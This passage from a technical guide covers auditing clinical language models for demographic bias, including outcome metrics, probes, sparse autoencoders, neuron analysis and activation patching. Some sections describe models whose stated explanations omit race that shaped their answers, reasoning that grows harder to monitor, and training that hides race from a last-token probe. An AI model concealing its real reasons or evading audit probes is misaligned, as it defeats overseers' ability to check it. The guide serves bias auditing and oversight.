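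Adjustment can hide bias, though. If a model penalises patients with no regular doctor, comparing only Black and White patients who lack one removes the effect that the audit should find. Adjusting for the nurse's triage level hides any bias that the model copied from the nurses. The auditor should report both the raw and adjusted gaps, and adjust only for factors that the list of permitted uses treats as medical.

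The cut-off for recommending a bed can also create a gap between groups, even when equal numbers in each need one. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, 30 of whom need a bed. In the first group, the records are detailed enough for the model to give 50 patients a risk of 50% and the other 50 a risk of 10%. In the second, the records contain little detail, perhaps because few patients have a regular doctor, so the model gives everyone a risk of 30%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

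With a cut-off of 40%, the model misses 5 of the 30 urgent patients in the first group and all 30 in the second. With a cut-off of 20%, it still misses 5 in the first group but none in the second. Which group is disadvantaged therefore depends on the cut-off, even when the model stays the same. Both groups always have the same cut-off, but an auditor could conclude that the second group's is lower, because at 20% only 30% of the beds recommended for that group are needed, compared with half for the first. Reporting missed cases at several cut-offs reveals this problem, and fuller records for the second group would do more to solve it than any adjustment to the scores.

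### Missing race data and small groups

Race fields in health records are often missing, outdated or inconsistent with how patients describe themselves, and *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* points out that the omissions are not random. Dropping patients of unknown race can therefore remove those for whom a model works worst. In the readmission study, the model missed 40.5% of cases in the group recorded as "other" or "unknown", the highest rate of any racial group, so the table should include that group.

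Wrong labels usually make a real gap look smaller. In the chest-pain example, suppose the records give the wrong race for 10% of the patients in need in each group. The group recorded as Black consists of 90 Black patients and 30 White ones, and its missed-case rate is 27.5%. The rate for the group recorded as White is 20.4%. The measured gap is therefore about 7 points, although the true gap is 10.

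Small groups are a more common obstacle. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* tested language models that classify symptoms in clinical notes, and one of its test sets included only two Black patients and one Asian patient. The paper rightly calls its comparison exploratory. The chest-pain example is larger, but its standard error is 5.1 points, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 5.1, or about 14 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 830 Black and 2,480 White patients who needed a bed. To reach those numbers, many hospitals would have to combine several years of records or pool data with other hospitals that use the same model and settings.

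### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An auditor who finds good calibration and unequal missed-case rates may wonder whether a better model could fix both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that in general it cannot. Their argument is short. Take a group of *N* patients, of whom a share *p* need a bed. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of patients in need, *Np*. Let *x* be the average score of the patients who need a bed, and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then

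Np = Np·x + N(1 − p)·y

and therefore

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups, *p* must be the same as well, unless prediction is perfect (*x* is 1 and *y* is 0). So when need differs between the groups, a calibrated but imperfect model has to give patients in the same situation different average scores depending on their group.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no recommendations. In an example with two groups of 1,000 patients, 400 in the first group and 200 in the second need a bed. In both groups, a model misses 20% of the patients who need a bed, and 80% of the beds it recommends are needed. It must then raise false alarms for 80 of the 600 patients in the first group who do not need a bed (13.3%) and 40 of the 800 in the second (5%). Raising the second rate to 13.3% would mean about 107 false alarms, and only 60% of the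 beds recommended for that group would then be needed.

A real model shows the same conflict. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two versions of a conventional model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, one with race as an input and one without. Both were generally well calibrated for every racial group. The published accuracy figures imply that the hospital admitted about 43% of White patients and 28% of Black patients. The last two rows below also follow from those figures.

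| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions missed, White patients | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| Admissions missed, Black patients | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| Predicted admissions that were correct, White patients | 74% | 74% |
| Predicted admissions that were correct, Black patients | 65% | 71% |

Adding race made the model's positive predictions more equally reliable, but it also made the model miss far more Black patients whom doctors later admitted. Overall accuracy was 76.75% with or without race, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either version.

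The auditor has to decide before the test which equality matters more. For urgent chest pain, it should be equality in missed cases, because an unnecessary admission does far less harm than an untreated heart attack. The mathematics also depends on the recorded admission rates, which may not reflect how ill the patients were. If doctors admit Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, part of the difference between 43% and 28% is label bias, and the version of the model that uses race has learned that bias.

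### Language models tested against real outcomes

The largest study to combine language models with patient outcomes is the triage audit mentioned earlier, UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, which Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in October 2026. They paired emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose whom to prioritise, and with neutral clinical information all three picked the right patient well above chance.

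The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Homelessness and substance use also caused harmful switches, but race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

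Some of these switches would occur even if the detail only made the model's choices more random, because a model well above chance has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The comparison between neutral and stigmatizing descriptions is therefore more informative. The stigmatizing version hurt performance more in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the pairs differed in fact as well as tone, such as "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today".

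The design also cannot show whether a model is wrong to use a detail in general. Frequent visitors might deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs. A model that had learned this would still do badly in the test, because the test adds the label only to patients who later got worse. Finding out whether the model is wrong would require comparing real frequent visitors with other patients.

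Like any swap test, the study left the proxies for race unchanged, so it does not show whether these models miss more real Black patients than White ones. Its results also varied by model, and it compared patients two at a time, whereas a triage nurse has to prioritize among many.

Other studies compare groups of real patients. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on transcripts and compared patients under 18 with adults. The share of patients the model rated positive differed by only one percentage point between the groups, but the share of true cases it identified differed by 16 points. An auditor who checked only how often the model gave positive ratings would have missed the larger difference.

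*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared language models with a graph neural network on two sets of health records. On the hospital records, the graph network had the best AUC for every racial group except Asian patients, for whom it scored 50%, no better than guessing. A small Llama model scored lower for most groups, but its lowest AUC was 56.4%. If the worst group's result were reported alongside the average, a hospital with many Asian patients could see which model to avoid.

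Intensive-care deaths are a cleaner label because they depend less on what staff chose to record. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) uses them to measure disparities by sex, age and race, and reports that case-based prompting improved fairness and accuracy without retraining.

### From a gap to its cause

A well-measured gap shows that patients in one group fare worse under the model, but not that the model used their race. The admission model missed a larger share of Black admissions than of White ones even without access to race, and the care-management algorithm had no access to race either. The researchers could measure what race added to the admission model only because they had trained it both with and without race. A hospital cannot make the same comparison for a purchased language model because it cannot retrain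 the model on text that never mentions race.

The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous, because a direct effect of race can cancel an effect that runs through proxies or case mix. Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's triage levels with actual hospital admissions and found a calibration gap of only 0.013, although the same model gave women the less urgent level about twice as often as men in matched pairs. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes a similar result from *Disparity Laundering*, in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang studied teams of language models that triage patients together. Adding "Black" to a note made the teams' decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none, yet such teams can pass checks of accuracy and group averages. The original note gave no race, so part of the shift may come from adding any label.

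A hospital that finds a gap in missed cases should protect patients immediately, for example by having a nurse review every case in which the model advises against a bed. The lasting remedy depends on the cause. A biased label requires retraining the model on a better outcome, and sparse records require collecting more information about the patient. If the model infers race from the rest of the note and lowers the urgency because of it, neither change is likely to be enough.

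## Finding the attribute inside the model with probes and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight triage model, has found a racial gap in missed heart attacks, and wants to know whether the model infers that a patient is Black from details in the note such as a postcode or "no regular doctor". To find out, an auditor has to read the model's activations. A linear probe looks for one attribute that the auditor names in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into thousands of features, which the auditor then has to interpret. Either tool can show that the model encodes race, meaning that its activations carry the information, but neither can show on its own that the model's answer depends on it.

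### Training and checking a linear probe

To train a probe, the auditor runs several thousand notes through the model, saves the activations at one layer and pairs them with each patient's recorded race. If *h* is the list of activations for a note, the probe estimates

P(Black | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where *w·h* means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The auditor then measures the probe's AUC on notes from other patients. Published probes mostly target race, sex and age, but the same procedure works for insurance status because billing records supply the labels.

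A probe needs to be tested on patients it was not trained on because it has so many weights. A probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, so with only 400 notes it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels "Black" and "White" were assigned at random. As a check, the auditor can repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, which should give an AUC of about 0.5 on new patients. One patient's notes should all be in the same set, training or test, or the probe can score well by using details specific to that patient.

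A probe for race may also have learned a diagnosis. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how well anyone could guess an attribute from a diagnosis alone. If a share *p*ₐ of one group and *p*ᵦ of the other have the diagnosis,

AUC from the diagnosis = 1/2 + |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ|/2

Suppose 40% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients have kidney disease. Predicting race from the diagnosis alone then gives an AUC of 0.60, so a probe for race that scores 0.60 may be detecting only kidney disease, which the model ought to encode. The auditor can check by calculating the probe's AUC separately for patients with and without the disease.

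This check can also reveal encoding that the overall figure doesn't show. He et al. tried to erase one attribute, whether a patient had a chest tube, from the activations of X-ray models. Afterward, classifiers could still detect who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though overall they predicted it less well than they could have from the diagnosis alone.

### Choosing which activations to read

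A language model produces separate activations for each token at every layer, and a probe's accuracy can depend on which tokens' activations it uses. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, gave Llama 3.1 8B discharge notes to summarise and trained probes to predict the patient's recorded race. They used five racial groups of equal size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt was right about 23% of the time, and a probe on the average activations across all tokens was right about 32% of the time.

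A separate classifier guessed race correctly from about 31% of the model's finished summaries and about 30% of the summaries that doctors had written. So despite the weak last-token result, the model still had access to this information when it wrote, probably through the rows for earlier tokens. For a model that answers only "Yes" or "No", the last token is the best place to start because the answer comes from that row, but the auditor should also report the average.

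Liu and colleagues also trained the model to hide race at the last token. Probe accuracy at that token fell to 20.3%, but a probe on the average of all the tokens still reached about 32%. A vendor could truthfully report only the 20.3%, so a contract that asks for a probe should specify the layer and the tokens. Telling the model in the prompt to be neutral about demographics had almost no effect.

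What a probe learns also depends on how its training notes indicate race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained some probes on clinical sentences that named the patient's race and others on sentences that implied it only through language or country of origin. They then multiplied each probe's weights by the matrix that the model uses to score output words, to see which words scored highest. The probes trained on explicit mentions produced words such as "Asian" and "African". Those trained on implicit mentions produced "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for Black patients, and "Russia" and "Moscow" for White patients, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in those sentences. An auditor who used this last probe on English-speaking patients would in effect be testing for signs of a Russian background instead of White race.

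The models' own guesses about race could also be badly wrong. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify patients as White, Black or Asian from such hints, it labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. If a triage model acted on such mistaken guesses, some of the harm would fall on patients outside the guessed group, and an outcome test that grouped patients by recorded race would understate the harm.

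### Encoding without use

Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the model uses race. The clearest evidence for this comes from models that read chest X-rays, which encode demographics "beyond human levels" according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they measured how well a probe could read it and how much accuracy a simple classifier lost in detecting ten findings, such as fluid on the lungs, when they removed the characteristic. To remove a characteristic, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from it, then retrained the classifier.

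| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Loss of AUC in detecting findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three characteristics to detect and by far the most useful. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in these patients explained about half of the variation in usefulness. Heart failure causes fluid on the lungs, so information about it helps a classifier that looks for fluid. Sex is easy to see on an X-ray but is little help in predicting most of the ten findings.

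A small loss of overall accuracy does not prove that race has no effect on Black patients. A model could rate every Black patient as slightly less ill and lose very little AUC, because most pairs of patients would still be ranked in the same order. Kim and colleagues also used a linear method to remove race, and a more flexible probe could still predict race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. They measured how much a linear classifier needs race to be accurate, which is a narrower question than whether it treats patients differently by race.

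They also compared accuracy between racial groups. On average, the AUC was 0.069 higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served group, and removing race barely changed the gap. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in how often each group had the findings and to chance variation in the smaller groups. A probe would have found race in these models and an outcome test would have found a gap, but the race information in the models did not explain the gap.

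The connection is stronger in some cases. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, removed sex, race and age together from the activations of two X-ray models. The first model had missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and the removal cut this gap from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4. In the second model, the gap fell only from 13.6 points to 10.1. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed in the first model, from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the data were compatible with no real change. Askari and Golnari may have found a larger effect than Kim and colleagues because they measured the rate of missed disease at a fixed cut-off, which can change for one group even when its AUC does not.

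Another possible harm is a breach of privacy, since an outsider can sometimes tell whether a patient's X-rays were in a model's training data. In all 72 of Askari and Golnari's tests on their main dataset, a patient's level of this risk was practically unrelated to how strongly the model encoded that patient's demographics.

These are image models with a small classifier on top, and a language model may behave differently. But in any model, a probe's AUC measures how much information about the attribute is present, and an auditor who reports it as a measure of bias will raise false alarms.

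### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe returns a single direction that mixes together everything associated with race in the training notes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels and tries to separate those ingredients. It is a small second network that someone trains on the activations of the language model, usually from one layer. Its first step converts the activations *h* of one token into a much longer list *z*:

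z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

*W*₁ is a table of weights, *b*₁ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in *z* is a latent. The next step tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents:

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of *W*₂ is the fixed direction that one latent contributes. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of all entries in z)

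The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, so the network learns to describe each token with as few of them as it can, and the setting λ determines how strict it is. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, Google has published autoencoders that turn 2,304 activations into about 16,000 latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. (They use a slightly different rule for zeroing the weak ones.)

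In the triage note about the man with chest pain, the autoencoder might rebuild the row for "pain" as

ĥ = b₂ + 6.0 × (heart symptoms) + 1.5 × (African-American) + 1.0 × (male)

where the words in brackets stand for the directions of three latents. An auditor can then intervene on one ingredient at a time. Setting the 1.5 to zero is ablation, and raising it is steering.

The autoencoder returns only numbers, so researchers have to add the names in brackets. They usually show another language model the passages where a latent is most active and ask it for a description. To test the description, they can check whether a model given only that description can pick out other passages where the latent is active.

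### A latent for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace applied this method to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital whose records Kim and colleagues used. Many published descriptions of the models' latents were wrong for medical text. One latent was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital's notes it was active on replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another, described as being about highway development, was active on text about blood vessels and dialysis, presumably because "bypass" is also a medical term. Because of such errors, an auditor who searches a public catalogue for "race" or "insurance" can miss the relevant latents. Ahsan and Wallace instead had Llama 3.1 70B write new descriptions from the clinical notes.

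To find latents related to race, they ran each summary through the model and recorded each latent's highest value in that summary. They then trained a probe to tell Black patients from White patients using those values, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. In both models, the new descriptions linked the latent with the largest weight to African-American ethnicity. That latent alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

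Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, which Ahsan and Wallace take as a sign that the task involves more than spotting the word. But this is an average over both groups, and the rate could be much higher among Black patients. If, for example, a tenth of the patients were Black and staff recorded race only for them, 43% of Black patients' summaries would state it. By He and colleagues' formula, a latent that only detected those statements would then reach an AUC of 0.715. An auditor can check for this by repeating the test on notes that never mention race.

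The passages that activated the latent are more informative than its AUC. It was most active on "Black" and "African-American", and it also responded to conditions more common among Black women, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In both models, it also responded to stigmatising content, including cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in GPT-OSS-20B, so the pattern is not limited to Gemma.

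These passages are the ones that activate the latent most strongly, so they do not show how often the word "cocaine" activates it. But the auditor can use them to find phrases to test that no list of cues for race would have suggested. For example, a swap test could compare notes with and without "previously in jail".

### Turning the latent up

A latent that is active on certain words may have no influence on the output. To find out, Ahsan and Wallace took 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then asked again while raising the latent for Black patients, which has index *r*, according to

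new *z*ᵣ = *z*ᵣ + α × (the largest value in z)

where α sets the strength. The models also had to state the patient's race on a line of its own, which shows whether the steering had worked. The smaller model called the patient Black every time, and the larger one 78% of the time. The share of patients whom the models considered at risk of belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 points in the larger.

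These effects are large, but they do not measure how much mentioning race changes the answer in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other cases to choose a strength, α, that produced a high share of "Yes" answers relative to how garbled the text became, which favored a strong effect on the answer. The latent is also active on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may have directly suggested violence as well as indicating that the patient was Black.

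As a comparison, Ahsan and Wallace steered the models towards White patients. The share of "Yes" answers fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger one, which makes it unlikely that every racial label would have the same effect. The comparison is imperfect because the middle layers had no latent specifically for White people. The candidates there were active on every use of the word "white", including "white blood cell", so they used latents from later layers. A tighter control would be to raise a latent for another ethnic group in the same layer by the same amount.

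### What the model's own explanation leaves out

Ahsan and Wallace also asked the models to explain each answer and searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", but found none. In one case, before steering, the smaller model answered "No" and found nothing in the patient's note to suggest a risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American, answered "Yes", and then cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

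The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can affect the result, but it may still leave out some of what affected it. In the tongue-cancer study, GPT-4o's explanations likewise never mentioned race when its approval rates for young men differed widely by race.

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team gives this as one reason for working on methods that read activations directly.

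An explanation that includes race as a reason is worth investigating, but the absence of race from an explanation is no evidence that the model didn't use it. If a vendor offers race-free explanations as proof of fairness, the auditor can run a swap test on the same cases and count how often the answer changes without the racial cue appearing in the stated reasons.

### Turning the latent off

If a model's bias depends on a latent, setting that latent to zero should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task. They asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They then repeated the task with the latent set to zero, and separately with an added instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

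| Condition | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the latent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation clearly did better than the instruction here. Hospitals rarely need invented patients, so the researchers then tested tasks closer to clinical use. They inserted "African-American" or "white" into real summaries and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used the Q-Pain cases, in which every patient should get pain relief. This time they switched off every latent whose description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

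| Task | Model | Logit difference, Black minus White version | Reduction in the whole logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five racial gaps were statistically significant. If the probability of "Yes" for a patient is 50%, a gap of 0.15 raises it to 54% and a gap of 0.51 raises it to 62%. In the pain cases, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one White patients.

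The percentages in the last column are relative to the model's whole preference for "Yes" over "No", not to the racial gap, so a small percentage can be a large share of the gap. If the logit difference for a patient were 10, a 2.9% reduction would be 0.29, more than half of a 0.51 gap. An audit should measure how much of the gap itself disappeared, and here ablation removed little of it. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth) and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy (about a sixth), and had no effect in the other three tasks.

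Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, and significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "Yes" for White patients. A similar instruction made Mistral-Small-3.2 less consistent in EQUITRIAGE, so a hospital that relies on such an instruction needs to test it on its own model and cases.

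### Why ablation did so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a simple task the model may use race in one place, so that a single latent makes a large difference, while in long clinical notes race is more spread out and entangled with medical concepts. If a model's latent for high blood pressure is also partly a latent for Black patients, switching it off to remove race also removes medical information. The auditor would then have to judge how much of each clinical latent represents race, although the autoencoder was supposed to make that clear.

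Ahsan and Wallace may also have picked the wrong layer. They intervened at layer 12 of 26 in the smaller model and layer 20 of 42 in the larger, then tried five consecutive layers from there on, with almost identical results. They did not test earlier layers. But the choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation. When a model gives a one-word answer, its later layers compute that answer entirely from the activations at layer 12. If the Black and White versions of a note still get different scores after the ablation, those activations must still differ. Some effect of the word "African-American" therefore remained at layer 12, outside the latents they had switched off. It might be easier to remove race from an earlier layer, because fewer layers would have mixed it into the activations for other words.

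The set of latents may have been incomplete. Ahsan and Wallace chose them by description, yet four of the five latents that best predicted race in the smaller model had descriptions with no obvious connection to race, such as "medication interactions" and terms for dementia. Google had also trained the autoencoders on general text, using the Gemma models as they were before instruction tuning. An autoencoder trained on clinical data might separate race from illness more cleanly. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* shows that such training is feasible. It describes latents from a model of hospital records that match known syndromes and agree with held-out diagnoses. But that model uses coded events instead of written notes, and the abstract includes no results on race.

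An auditor can narrow down these explanations using the two versions of a note from a swap test. The auditor runs the model's activations for both versions through the autoencoder and subtracts one set of latents from the other to see which latents the racial word changes. If the differences are mostly in latents for high blood pressure or kidney disease, race is entangled with medical concepts. If they are in latents for ethnicity that the first search missed, the original set of latents was incomplete. The differences may also lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in which case no choice of latents will remove them.

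### Reading neurons directly

Several researchers argued in 2026 that auditors may not need an autoencoder at all. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that the model has from its own training. For a given token, the layer adds to the row

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* and *v*ⱼ is a fixed direction. This has the same form as the autoencoder's reconstruction, but the neurons are part of the model and add exactly what the formula says, so an auditor who studies them has no reconstruction error to worry about.

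For years most of the field considered neurons too muddled to interpret, since a single neuron may be active on several unrelated subjects. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more active neurons than active latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons predictable and concisely describable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay.

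An auditor still has more neurons to examine in a larger model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

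A bias audit should benefit most from this work's idea of looking at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both in a question about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. When judged by what they add, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron that is active on "no regular doctor" could look harmless if it is listed only by what activates it, but an auditor would want to know whether it adds "Black" or "uninsured".

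Hu and colleagues selected neurons by comparing the direction each one adds with the direction of a probe for race. They found such neurons in all three models they tested, but the neurons promote different words in different models. One in Qwen2.5-7B promotes words such as "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", while one in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "Jamaica" and "Caribbean". A list of racial neurons from one model therefore can't be used to audit another. A neuron's activity also didn't show how important it was. In Llama, neurons for Asian countries and languages were more active than neurons for explicit terms like "Asian", but they had less influence on which race the model named.

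Probes still work better when the auditor has labelled notes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons they picked from descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons may be more helpful for attributes that hospitals record badly, such as housing, which have too few reliable labels to train a probe. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model, which is relevant to a hospital whose vendor has adapted an open model.

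*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another new method, which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions include user traits that the text only implies, such as gender, and Anthropic used them in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers have published trained versions for popular open models, so an auditor could run one of these models on a triage note that never states race and check whether the description identifies the patient as Black.

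Training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true, and the describing model may add unsupported details. For example, if the activation contains "sickle cell", the describing model might write "Black patient" even though the triage model had not inferred this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own audit findings with independent methods. A hospital could do the same by training a probe on the same activations and testing it separately on patients with and without sickle cell disease.

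## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

To find out whether a model's answer depends on something in its activations, an auditor has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Ahsan and Wallace did this by raising a sparse autoencoder's latent for Black patients, which increased the predicted risk of belligerence. Two other methods need no autoencoder. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, and concept erasure removes the difference between groups from the activations. Both can provide evidence that the model uses what it encodes, which a probe cannot, but they can also produce effects that never occur when the model reads a real note.

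### Copying activations between two runs

Suppose an auditor gives a triage model two notes about chest pain that differ only in the word "woman" or "man". The logit difference is 0.8 for the woman and 1.4 for the man. The auditor saves the activations from the man's run, then runs the woman's note again and replaces the activations at one token in one layer with the saved ones. The later layers carry on from there as usual. The result is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

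share restored = (*d* after patching − *d* for the woman) / (*d* for the man − *d* for the woman)

| Activations copied from the man's run | Logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| The word "woman"/"man", layer 3 | 1.34 | 90% |
| The word "woman"/"man", layer 20 | 0.86 | 10% |
| The final token, layer 20 | 1.28 | 80% |
| Every token, layer 20 | 1.40 | 100% |

In this invented example, the row for the word carries most of the effect of sex at layer 3. By layer 20, most of the effect runs through the final token, which the model uses to produce its answer. Patching every token in a layer should restore exactly 100%, because the later layers compute the answer from that layer alone. Any other figure points to a programming mistake. The two notes must have the same number of tokens, or the copied rows will not line up.

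Because the notes differ in one word, the patch can transfer only the effects of that word. Activations from another patient's note would also carry information about that patient's illness. The share is meaningless if the gap is close to zero, so patching is most useful after a swap test has found an effect.

### Gender and race in a model given clinical tasks

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% were. The real American shares are about 76% and 64%. The researchers then ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and copied what one layer's neurons produced at "Male" into the last token of the disease's name. They measured the effect with a rewrite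 score:

rewrite score = (P("Male") after patching − P("Male") before) / (1 − P("Male") before)

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it raises the probability of "Male" to 1. The average score over six diseases was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the network. Copying the activations at their natural strength did not reliably change the patients' gender, but doubling them made every invented patient a man. The rest of the case changed little, and the text remained fluent.

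Activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect once the researchers scaled them up. At five times their natural strength, they even changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because". The model seems to represent maleness similarly whether a text states or implies it, so a diagnosis can reveal a patient's sex even after someone deletes every gendered word. Activations from "preeclampsia", a disorder of pregnancy, had the opposite effect without any scaling, raising the share of women among invented colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

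Of the patients the model generated, 69% of those with sarcoidosis were Black and 74% of those with hepatitis B were Asian, compared with real shares of about 38% and 21%. Race was spread across more layers than gender. An early layer and several middle layers all affected the patient's race, and patching any one of them changed fewer patients than it had for gender. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers at once changed more. An auditor who patches one layer at a time could therefore underestimate how much the model uses race.

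Ahsan and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 summaries of real hospital stays by women with anxiety, asking whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they first replaced gendered words with "patient". They then assigned a gender or race by patching the final token at double strength, and compared the results with those from prompts that stated the gender or race.

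| Difference in how often the model predicted a risk | Assigned by patching | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White patients | 8.25 points | 4.3 points |

The two figures for gender are close, which suggests that the patch acts much like the word. For race, the patch had about twice the effect of the word. Ahsan and colleagues note that models can have implicit biases that explicit prompts do not reveal, which could explain the difference. Doubling the activations may also have exaggerated the effect, and the patched result for race varied widely between four wordings of the question. Repeating the test without doubling the activations would help to separate these explanations. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so whether the gender difference is a fault depends on the auditor's list of permitted uses.

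### Reversing neurons tied to race

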